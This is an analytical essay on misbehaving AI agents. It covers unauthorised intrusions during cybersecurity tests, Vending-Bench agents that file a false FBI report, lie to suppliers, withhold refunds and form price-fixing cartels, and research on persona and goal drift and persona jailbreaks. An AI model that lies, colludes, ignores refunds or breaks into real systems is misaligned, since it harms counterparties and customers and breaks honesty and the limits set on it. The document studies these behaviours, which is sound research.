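Hubinger's point that fiction is no excuse became a practical concern in 2026. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of several incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described the environment as simulated, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

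At Summit Bridge, Claude behaved better in runs where it said it was being tested. In the cybersecurity tests, the belief that nothing was real seems to have made breaking in look acceptable, although the owners of the systems suffered a real intrusion.

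## A simulated vending business with breakdowns and profitable lies

A blackmail test ends within a few emails, but *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents the duller job of running a simulated vending machine for months. Some of the early agents broke down dramatically and lost money. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses. The company's 2026 reports describe agents that run the business competently but lie to suppliers and ignore customers who want refunds.

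### Running the machine

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a machine with twelve slots. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and emails them. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies using information about the real companies. A second agent does the physical work, such as stocking the machine and collecting cash, on the first agent's instructions. A formula calculates each day's sales from prices, product range, weather, season and day of the week.

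Each command advances the clock by five minutes to five hours. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices. The program shows the agent only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so the agent has a notepad and two databases for older information.

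Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 over five runs. A person who did the job once, for five hours, finished with $844. But every model failed in some runs, usually after the same small mistake. The agent tried to stock goods on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, but they arrived later that day. It could have recovered by checking again in the afternoon.

### A $2 fee becomes a federal crime

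In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made this mistake and also misread the rules, believing the business would fail after ten days without sales. It searched for emergency contacts, wrote to an executive team that did not exist and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging the daily $2, the agent took this for theft from a closed business and reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI.

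Whenever the agent stopped using its tools, the program sent the same sentence telling it to continue its mission. The agent replied that the business was dead and that only law enforcement could deal with it. It wrote later replies as an entry in a federal crime database and then as a notice from the laws of physics, and finally sent an empty message. By its own count it had lost $24 and still had $476, which is also the lowest final net worth of any Claude 3.5 Sonnet run.

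The early steps make some sense if the agent was pursuing a goal with false beliefs, since someone who had really closed a business and kept seeing charges might well complain. The later steps don't, because the agent still had most of its money and refused to do anything that could earn more. Story completion explains them better. The program's reminder was bland, but the agent's recent history was full of its own emails headed "URGENT" and "FINAL NOTICE", and a criminal investigation is a natural way to continue that story.

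Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly believed that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, and its deadlines for legal action shrank from 30 days to one second. In one email it demanded $30,926.50, which is the correct total of a $272.50 refund, 77 days of fees at $2 a day, and $30,500 for the destruction of the business. But suppliers in this simulation answer only when a new day begins, so a one-second deadline could not have helped the agent.

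The same kind of mistake led to very different behavior in other models. For about 1,300 messages, o3-mini typed its commands as ordinary sentences instead of using the correct format, politely announcing each time that it would now move to the next day. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up, begged for something to do and offered to write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine. It then began narrating itself in the third person, as a listless agent checking its inbox without hope. While telling this story, it noticed the date on an old email, worked out that its goods had arrived, and went back to selling them. A dramatic transcript therefore doesn't always mean the business is failing, since in this case the story led the agent back to its goal.

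Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents broke down because their memory had filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically stopped selling 51 days after its memory was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. They concluded that text length could not fully explain the breakdowns. Nine averages are too few to rule out a moderate link, and the test didn't examine what the text said. An agent reading 30,000 tokens of its own threats may behave differently from one reading 30,000 tokens of sales figures. Replacing the first angry email with a neutral one and rerunning the simulation from there would test this, and measurements inside the model might too.

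These models are long out of date. Newer ones can still escalate, but more coherently. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) describes six current assistants trying to recover £350 for a train ticket after the claims deadline. In 15 simulated days, Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages, 50 of them to an MP's office, and three of the agents threatened to go to court. Fable 5.1 falsely blamed the late claim on a mother's illness. The escalation is excessive, but a politician or a court might conceivably help, whereas nobody can pay a refund in one second.

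### Lies that lower the price

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a year and makes the other businesses less honest. Suppliers may overcharge or switch the terms of a deal, and reliable ones can go bankrupt. Customers can demand refunds at any time. The score is now the agent's bank balance at the end of the year.

The prompt names the agent Charles Paxton, tells it to "maximize profits and your bank account balance over the course of one year", and says it will be "judged solely" on that balance. This states the payoff, but it also suggests a character, a trader who cares only about money. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a report on a model released that February, quotes wording that suggests this character more strongly. It tells the agent to do "whatever it takes", a phrase film characters often use shortly before breaking the law.

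Claude Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer buying exclusively from them, although it had also been ordering from competitors. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, the supplier cut its prices by 40%. In its review of the year, the agent listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies.

Andon Labs' September post, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), provides the most detailed evidence. Models often misremember prices, so the company counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or if its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. Claude Opus 5.5 lied several times by this standard. In one run, it was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier refused to give it a discount. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that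 price.

In another run, Opus 5.5 estimated that it had been paying about 1.2 times a benchmark price and decided to aim for 0.95 times the benchmark, or about 0.79 times what it had been paying (0.95 / 1.2). It then sent a new supplier a list of what it said were its former distributor's prices, but each was 0.78 to 0.80 times the real price. The false prices roughly matched what it wanted to pay.

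The table compares eight models' average final balances over five or six runs, and whether Andon Labs caught them lying to suppliers.

| Model | Final balance | Lied to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | None found |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
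| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | None found |

The models that didn't lie came first, fifth and last, so lying is not necessary for a high score. It may still have raised the scores of the models that did it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessors but made less money, although it could also have been a worse trader. *AutoVend*, a newer vending benchmark, rightly warns that it is hard to tell from final results alone why agents succeed. Researchers could test a lie's effect by rerunning the same negotiation with an honest request for $1.00, since the competing supplier might have agreed to that too.

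### Price-fixing and betrayal

In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model noted that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved toward similar arrangements.

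One of these games reads like a story of betrayal. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian retelling of a TechCrunch report, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for no less than $2.15. As soon as they agreed, it cut its price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 sent an angry email but declined to report Sol, calling the move competitive rather than fraudulent. When Opus 5 also cut its price to $2.14, Sol complained to the management, an email address that always replied that it might or might not act, and demanded a penalty.

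The price war follows a familiar plot, but the prices also make good business sense. A one-cent cut was enough to take a rival's customers, and matching it was the obvious way to win them back. Sol's complaint cost nothing and could have removed a competitor. The agents may have been acting out a story, but they accurately judged what each step would earn.

Motives are harder to judge when an agent only describes a plan. In Andon Labs' June post *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 considers supplying a competitor to profit from "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." A film villain or a business consultant might say this, so the quote alone doesn't show whether the model was following a familiar story or pursuing profit.

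### The breakdown and the lie, step by step

The two kinds of episode differ at almost every stage.

| | Report to the FBI (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Invented price (Claude Opus 5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Goods were not there yet | Supplier refused a discount |
| Belief | False: someone is robbing a closed business | True: sodas cost $1.35 each |
| Action | Reports a crime | Claims to pay $1.00 |
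| Recipient | An agency with no part in the simulation | A supplier who can lower the price |
| Next step | Makes wilder claims and stops trading | Buys at the lower price |
| Result | $476, against an average of $2,218 | Saves 35 cents per soda |

Like the false pleas of poverty in the virtual town, the lie went to someone who could give the agent what it wanted. The agent also stopped once it had the lower price, whereas the breakdown continued long after it could have helped. The lie is therefore better explained as an attempt to get an outcome. But inventing a rival offer is also a stock move in haggling scenes, and a model could have learned it from them, so this evidence isn't proof.

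Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, though it lied to suppliers and refused refunds. If it cared only about its balance, it must have concluded each time that a cartel would be unprofitable, which is possible given how Sol treated its partners. It seems at least as likely that the model was playing a character who wants profit but refuses to fix prices, particularly as Anthropic may have trained it to avoid the cartels that its predecessor kept joining.

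### Changing the fee, the refunds and the goal

The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if the simulation changed.

| Change | Story completion | Outcome pursuit | Character with goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $2 fee becomes an unexplained $2 deposit | Still finds a crime to report | Keeps the money and carries on | Carries on if the character is a trader |
| The company reimburses all refunds | Still refuses to pay | Pays customers | Pays if the character wants only profit |
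| The same goal in flat language | Lies much less | Lies as often | Lies less if the old wording suggested a ruthless trader |

In this simulation, an agent that just follows instructions is hard to tell apart from one pursuing an outcome, because the instruction is to pursue the outcome. The lies therefore show how far a model will go to carry out an assignment, but not that it wants money when nobody has asked it to make any.

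Backlund and Petersson varied the daily fee, using GPT-4o mini and five runs for each setting. At $5 a day, every run ended before the hundredth day, which is unsurprising because $500 covers exactly 100 days at that rate. With no fee, the agent did not sell more, and it tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. A profit-seeking agent has no reason to do this, because each can of soda earns the same with or without a fee. But an agent that only wanted to avoid bankruptcy could relax, and an agent continuing a story about a struggling business would no longer have a struggle to write about.

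Cutting the starting balance to $100 also reduced sales sharply, probably because the agent had less time and money to place a first order. Raising it to $2,500 had little clear effect. These runs used one weak model and measured sales, so they don't show whether a different fee would have prevented the threats and crime reports.

The refund rules matter more for current models. Andon Labs lists price, weather, season and day of the week among the things that determine sales, but not how the agent treated earlier customers, so ignoring a complaint may not reduce later sales. TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 saw no clear penalty for ignoring refund requests, and that it paid customers a total of $8.54 in six Arena games. If that reasoning guided its behavior, it should pay more refunds in a simulation where unhappy customers stop coming back. Andon Labs' comparisons don't test this,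 because they run different models through the same simulation.

Rewording the goal, perhaps as "the evaluation metric is the closing balance," without changing the scoring would best test whether the prompt leads models to play a ruthless trader. GPT-6 Astra's record shows that the current wording does not force a model to lie, but it could still be encouraging other models to do so.

Another difficulty is that agents may not believe the suppliers they lie to are real. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation, and lying to a computer program about prices harms nobody. But this belief doesn't always make a model ruthless. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2, which remembered the original research paper, including the values that determine how well each product sells. It suspected that bankrupt suppliers were traps and that complaints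 were test questions. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. Fable 5.2 may have been acting out a story about an exam, and doing so seems to have cost it money.

### A real shop

A real shop removes some of this doubt because its customers and money are real. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison quotes the opening of its prompt in *Project Vend*: "You are the owner of a vending machine." The prompt included an instruction to make profits and a warning that Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack.

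At the end of March, according to Anthropic, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and became irritated when a real employee pointed this out. During the night it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it sent a series of alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fools' Day and recorded a meeting, which never took place, in which the security team told it that someone had made it believe it was human as a joke. After that it returned to normal.

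None of this made any money, and the address shows that at least one detail came from fiction. Claudius also ended the episode with a plot twist, much as Gemini 2.0 Flash had done in the simulation. The prompt may have contributed by calling the agent an owner, a role people usually fill, although it also described the agent as digital. The setup also misled Claudius, since its email tool could not send real email and its wholesaler was Andon Labs posing as one. Anthropic could not fully explain the episode, and because it happened only once, nobody can tell which of these details mattered.

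The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used newer models and added a chief executive, an agent named Seymour Cash. The name, a pun on "see more cash", is an obvious cue for a greedy boss, but the agent did not act like one. Discounts fell by about 80%, but The Decoder reports that Seymour approved Claudius's requests to give customers special deals eight times as often as it refused them. At night, the two agents discussed "eternal transcendence" and "infinite perfection" instead of sales.

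These conversations earned no money and had little to do with running a shop. Neither the prompt's goal nor the boss's name explains them. More likely, two chatty agents were answering each other with no customers to interrupt, and each replied to a solemn message with a more solemn one. Anthropic eventually reduced the problem with firmer prompts, which shows that instructions could affect it but doesn't show what started it.

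The real shop differed from the simulation mainly in its customers, who could argue, joke and keep asking. Anthropic's employees goaded Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Claudius was far more generous than the agents that later refused refunds in simulation, but it ran on an older model, so the setting may not explain the difference. The customers were also unusual. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven real vending machines, all in the offices of AI companies and related firms, where people know they are dealing with an experiment and may enjoy trying to break it.

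In late 2026, Andon Labs moved beyond offices with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents invent their own businesses and sell to the public. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, having sold nothing and spent little on advertising. The rules required easy refunds, so the agents could not openly adopt the policy that had saved Opus 4.6 money in simulation. They also had few opportunities to break the rule, since even one of the busier businesses, Santa Picked Up, made only four sales.

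## Persona drift in long conversations

In persona drift, a model gradually moves away from the character it started as. Anthropic's shop agent changed character when it claimed to be human, but it still promised to deliver its customers' orders. In goal drift, an agent moves away from the goal its prompt set. For example, an agent managing an investment fund may be told to keep the portfolio's carbon emissions low, but fill it with oil companies after months of complaints about poor returns. It can do this while still sounding like the same careful analyst.

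A long-running agent writes much of its own prompt, so drift in either its persona or its goal could carry it along a narrative arc. Suppose a town's treasurer, whose goal is to balance the budget, loses a vote and writes in its diary that nobody else on the council is honest. When a later prompt includes this entry, the model is continuing the diary of a lone honest official, so the next entry is likely to be angrier. The other agents' replies to the angry treasurer also become part of the record. If the persona drifts, the treasurer becomes an embittered outcast, and setting fire to the town hall starts to be in character. If the goal drifts, the treasurer may stay calm and polite, but after a week of entries about the mayor, it works to ruin the mayor instead of balancing the budget. It might then burn the town hall to destroy the mayor's records.

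### Measuring a persona inside a model

Persona drift is hard to judge from a transcript alone. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured it from activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token. The study used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues first had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. The model answered 240 questions under each of five prompts per character, which gave 1,200 answers for each character. Another model filtered out answers that didn't express the character. The researchers then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector (a long list of numbers) for each character. They did the same for answers the model gave when it wasn't playing a character.

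Next, they looked for the direction in which the characters' vectors differed most. It was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 in how the characters lined up along it. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were toward one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were toward the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis that runs in nearly the same direction:

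axis = average for the default Assistant − average for the other characters

To place a reply on this axis, they use projection, which means multiplying each number in the reply's average activations by the matching number in the axis and adding the results. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. If the Assistant's average is (8, 2) and the characters' average is (2, 4), the axis is (6, −2). A reply at (7, 1) scores 7 × 6 − 1 × 2 = 40, and a reply at (3, 3) scores 12. The Assistant's average scores 44 and the characters' average scores 4, so the first reply is closer to the Assistant and the second is closer to the other characters.

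Shifting a model's activations along the axis also changes its behavior. When the researchers prompted Qwen to play an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. After they shifted its activations away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Larger shifts often made the models write mystical, theatrical prose. In Qwen, "dramatic" and "subversive" are among the traits at the end of the axis farthest from the Assistant, which is roughly what we would expect if moving away from the Assistant made a model more likely to continue a dramatic story.

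### Which conversations drift

Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened in all three tested models, whichever of the three other models played the user. Emotional confessions, requests to write in a particular voice, and demands that the model describe its inner experience caused drift. Checklists and technical questions kept the model close to the Assistant.

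Drift in these conversations depended more on the latest message than on earlier drift. The user's last message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the one before. In one conversation, Qwen agreed to play a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice. After the user asked several ordinary questions about investing, Qwen's activations returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. In a simulated town, a routine task such as bookkeeping might likewise reverse the drift caused by a long conversation about destiny. But the "user" there is usually another agent or the agent's own memory, so a dramatic message is likely to prompt another.

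Drift also made harmful answers more likely. Lu and colleagues gave a model a role, asked it an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request. The farther the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The demon role led to more harmful answers than the angel role, although the two are about equally far from the Assistant. Distance from the Assistant therefore shows that a model has left its usual character, but not whether the new character is harmful.

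### Limiting the drift

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which changes the activations only when they fall below a threshold on the axis:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations, v is the axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the projection and τ is the threshold. If τ is 10 and the projection is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 4, the minimum is −6, so the formula adds 6 units of the axis and brings the projection up to 10. The best settings applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

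They tested capping on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that assign the model a harmful persona. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of request without a persona. Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without reducing their overall ability on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence.

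The evidence that capping prevents harm from gradual drift is more limited, because it comes from replays of a few conversations. In one of the original conversations, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. In the replay with the cap, its reply acknowledged the distress and suggested contact with other people.

None of these were frontier models, and none used extended reasoning. They also started as the default Assistant, whereas an agent in a sandbox starts in an assigned role, such as villager or sheriff. Such an agent could drift toward a more dramatic character or back toward the Assistant.

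### Long coding sessions

Fifteen turns is a short session for an agent. For *ContextEcho* (2026), Ding, Yu and colleagues collected 57 real work sessions, mostly coding, one of which ran to 9,643 agent steps. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favorite programming language, and discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the original session. For comparison, they asked the same question after filler text of the same length. A model that says it has no preferences after the filler might answer "Python" after the real session.

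On one long session, 17 of 23 models moved at least 0.30 points on a 3-point scale of how Assistant-like their answers were. The shift usually appeared early and did not keep growing. Text from another session, or the same session shuffled, caused a similar shift. These results fit poorly with the idea of an agent slowly following its own story. Automatic summaries, which programs use to shorten a long history, didn't reliably reset the drift, but a reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual style in nearly all the models.

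The measured size of the drift depends on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge, a Claude model, gave ratings that shifted by an average of 0.165 points, but the ratings of five judges from different model families differed even in the direction of the shift. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. Becoming willing to name a favorite language is also a much smaller change than becoming willing to commit arson.

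Some apparent drift may come from a software fault. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines agents that lose the system prompt defining their persona when a session resumes, a bug that users of several agent programs have reported. The old conversation still describes the character, but the model may no longer speak as that character. Anyone studying a simulated town that runs for weeks should check that each agent still has its system prompt.

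### A fund manager's change of goal

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures goal drift by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The prompt gave the agent one goal, either to maximize profits or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and stakeholder emails that argued for the other goal without ordering the agent to adopt it. The drift score is how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that the agent spends on stocks suited to its assigned goal. If the share is 80% without the pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

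In another version, the agent had to pursue profits temporarily and then return to its main goal of low emissions. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test on newer models, with a slightly different score and a more explicit prompt. They also had the newer models take over from an older agent that had already drifted.

| Experiment | Assigned goal | Pressure | Length | Result |
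|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues | Profit | Messages about the environment | 30 quarters | Scores of 0.51 to 0.93 |
| Arike and colleagues | Low emissions | Messages about poor returns | 30 quarters | Scores of 0.25 to 0.37 |
| Arike and colleagues | Low emissions, after a period of seeking profit | The agent's own earlier trades, with or without messages | Up to 64 quarters, then 10 more | Little drift in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, substantial drift in GPT-4o mini after only 16 quarters |
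| Menon and colleagues | Profit | Messages about the environment | 30 quarters | Almost no drift in the newer models |
| Menon and colleagues | Profit | GPT-4o mini's record of drifting, plus messages | 10 quarters after the takeover | Several models continued the drift, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered |

The scores in the first two rows come from a prompt that only stated the goal. Drift fell significantly when the prompt added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a real fund manager would also take notice of angry stakeholders. Messages that appealed to the model's helpfulness, such as by mentioning pension funds, worked better than blunt demands. An agent that responds to such an appeal may be weighing outcomes rather than following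 a story.

The version with a temporary goal is better evidence that an agent's own record can make it drift from its main goal. Arike and colleagues tested three explanations. The distance from the opening prompt was not enough to explain the effect, because a long stretch of one repeated token caused much less drift than a real history. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of random replies. They concluded that agents copy the pattern of their past behavior, though most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant. Copying random strings continues the text without following a plot, so an agent in a simulated town could keep committing crimes because it had committed them before, even if no story called for them. The third explanation was that some models resist drift by reminding themselves of the main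 goal. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record instead of its own, but it still drifted much more than Claude, so such reminders seem to play a smaller part.

Menon and colleagues also had agents pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the opening prompt to ask for low emissions without changing the history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually did. The messages now contained arguments for profit too, so the history was not the only obstacle.

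The same tendency was weaker in a simulated emergency room. Agents there had to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths gave them reasons to treat the sickest first. Most models that took over from a drifting agent returned to the assigned goal. This made sicker patients wait, so resisting drift is not always good behavior.

The model's own values probably affect drift as well. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents a rule to follow while they built software, and found that they abandoned some rules much more readily than others. It identifies how well a rule fits the model's values as a likely factor, along with outside pressure and accumulated context. None of these experiments changed the story while keeping the goal and the pressure fixed, so they can't show how much of the drift came from the story.

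### Two copies of the same model

Models also drift when the setup offers them nothing to gain. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the report released with the model, describes conversations between two copies of it. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up such conversations recalls that basically all of them moved quickly to consciousness and philosophy, then to spirals of gratitude, and finally to something like spiritual bliss. One transcript in the forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* ends with the two copies exchanging "Namaste" and stage directions for silence.

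An attractor state is a pattern that a system keeps settling into from different starting points. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, report that more than 90% of Opus 4's conversations with itself reached this state. It could also interrupt work. The system card text quoted in *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* says that Claude models entered the state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave them specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. Shorter conversations usually ended before reaching it. Nautilus reprints a passage about conversations of around seven turns, in which the copies discussed consciousness and thanked each other before finishing naturally. The two night-shift agents in Anthropic's shop, who discussed "eternal transcendence", may have fallen into the same pattern.

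As in the shop, each copy may have answered the other's enthusiasm with slightly more of its own. An angry exchange between two agents in a town could escalate the same way. Outcome pursuit explains these conversations less easily, although a model might like talking about consciousness, just as Claude preferred the coin to land on heads when that meant a pleasant task.

Later models converge on other themes. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of a later Anthropic system card, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4, at about 72%, and for Opus 4, at about 35%. For Opus 4.6 it was performativity, and for Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself. The 35% for Opus 4 doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier 90%, since a conversation can end in bliss without being mainly about consciousness. These models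 presumably learned from many of the same books, so the books alone can't explain why their themes differ. Each model's later training probably matters too.

Ko and Geiping tested whether this happens outside Claude by having various models each debate a copy of itself on 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply to a vector that represents its meaning and style, then removed the effect of the topic. Each model's final replies formed their own cluster. For each model, they divided the distance to the nearest other model's cluster by the spread of its own. This ratio ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and any value above 1 means the clusters are separate. The clusters also appeared when neither copy had a side to defend. When different models debated, some influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku's partners took on its habit of commenting on the conversation, while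 GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

Conversations between models can converge on spiritual themes, but they can also converge on simple repetition. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), most pairs of models talked coherently for a while and then repeated each other's last sentence until the 25th and final turn. A simulated town whose agents all run on one model may therefore develop a shared theme or catchphrase that looks like culture but comes from the model's tendencies.

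### Models that play villains badly

If drifting agents simply became whatever a dramatic story called for, models should be good at playing villains. They aren't especially good at it. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had models play 800 characters from fiction, with 200 at each of four moral levels. Another model looked for places where the performance didn't fit the character and deducted points. The average scores were:

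| Character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

The largest drop in scores comes between flawed heroes and egoists, so models already struggle with characters who merely put themselves first. Among villains' traits, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness lowered scores the most. In one scene, two scheming rulers from a fantasy novel are supposed to outwit each other. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the scene into a shouting match with shoving, while GLM-4.6, which scored highest at playing villains among the 18 models and settings tested, wrote a tense exchange of veiled provocations.

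Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. That is plausible, and Claude Opus 4.1 ranked 16th. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked even lower, and the benchmark doesn't compare any model with a version of itself that lacks safety training. The scores also come from a single scene with an assigned role, so they don't show which way a character drifts over many days.

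Still, the results are evidence that a villain's arc is not the easiest continuation for every model. They may help explain why Claude agents committed no crimes in a town whose prompt offered several criminal roles. They are less reassuring about violence, because the models that failed to be cunning often became openly aggressive. An agent that plays a schemer badly in a virtual town might attack someone. The benchmark also makes it harder to dismiss the vending agents' lies as good acting, because Claude Opus 5.5's invented prices were subtle and well aimed. However, Opus 5.5 is a much newer model than any that Yi and colleagues tested.

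### Drift inside a simulated world

*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a simulated town. It placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a desert where water was scarce. Their personas ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. Each agent had a permanent file describing its original values, moral limits, personality and goals, and a second copy that it could edit. When an agent had stored enough important memories, the program showed it both files and prompted it to say whether it had changed.

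In nine runs of up to 300 time steps, the agents added 111 moral limits to their files, 27 of which were promises not to deceive themselves. Drusa, a ruthless character, wrote, "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power." In one set of conditions, the seven ruthless agents gained nine moral limits overall, but the gain fell to one when Ng and colleagues merged near-duplicates and counted only limits that protected others.

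This small change could be drift back toward the Assistant, which would fit the weak villains in Yi and colleagues' benchmark. It could also be a narrative arc, because a ruthless survivor who finds a conscience in the desert is a familiar character. Ng and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and add that showing an agent its old and new files may suggest to the agent that it should have changed. Running the same simulation without personas would help separate these explanations, but Ng and colleagues haven't yet done this.

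The edits also don't show that behavior changed. One agent, Hale, revised its identity five times in one run without completing a trade. Many others died before they could revise anything. In a separate test of how often agents should reflect, only 8 of 75 agent histories included any revision.

Few studies have measured persona drift or goal drift inside a multi-agent town over weeks. Lu and colleagues followed single conversations, Arike and colleagues followed single fund managers, and the desert runs were short and used one model. Emergence World ran for 15 days, but on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't read. Readers therefore can't tell from the published record whether Mira's persona had moved away from the Assistant before the first fire, or whether Gemini had been playing an arsonist from the start.

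## Rebellion on an AI-only social network, and the people behind it

Anyone studying the virtual town can read the prompt its agents received, but on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, the public saw only the posts. Agents founded a religion, claimed to be conscious and published manifestos against humanity. Fortune (2026) reported that posts about "overthrowing" humans had alarmed many people. Researchers then found signs that people were behind much of this activity, so a dramatic post could also be a story that a person made up and an agent published.

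### Heartbeats and personality files

Moltbook works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and forums on different topics. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. The owner chooses the agent's language model, and text files hold the rest of its setup. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, MEMORY.md summarizes its past, and HEARTBEAT.md lists what to do each time a scheduler wakes the agent. At Moltbook's launch, agents were supposed to visit every four hours or more, read the feed and decide whether to write anything.

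Any of these files can contain a genre cue. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) quotes OpenClaw's default personality file: "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Moltbook's instructions suggested starting a discussion about life as an agent. Owners could add whatever they liked, which is why *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares a Moltbook agent to a "programmable persona". An agent that wondered in public whether it was conscious could have been following any of these texts, and readers had no way to check.

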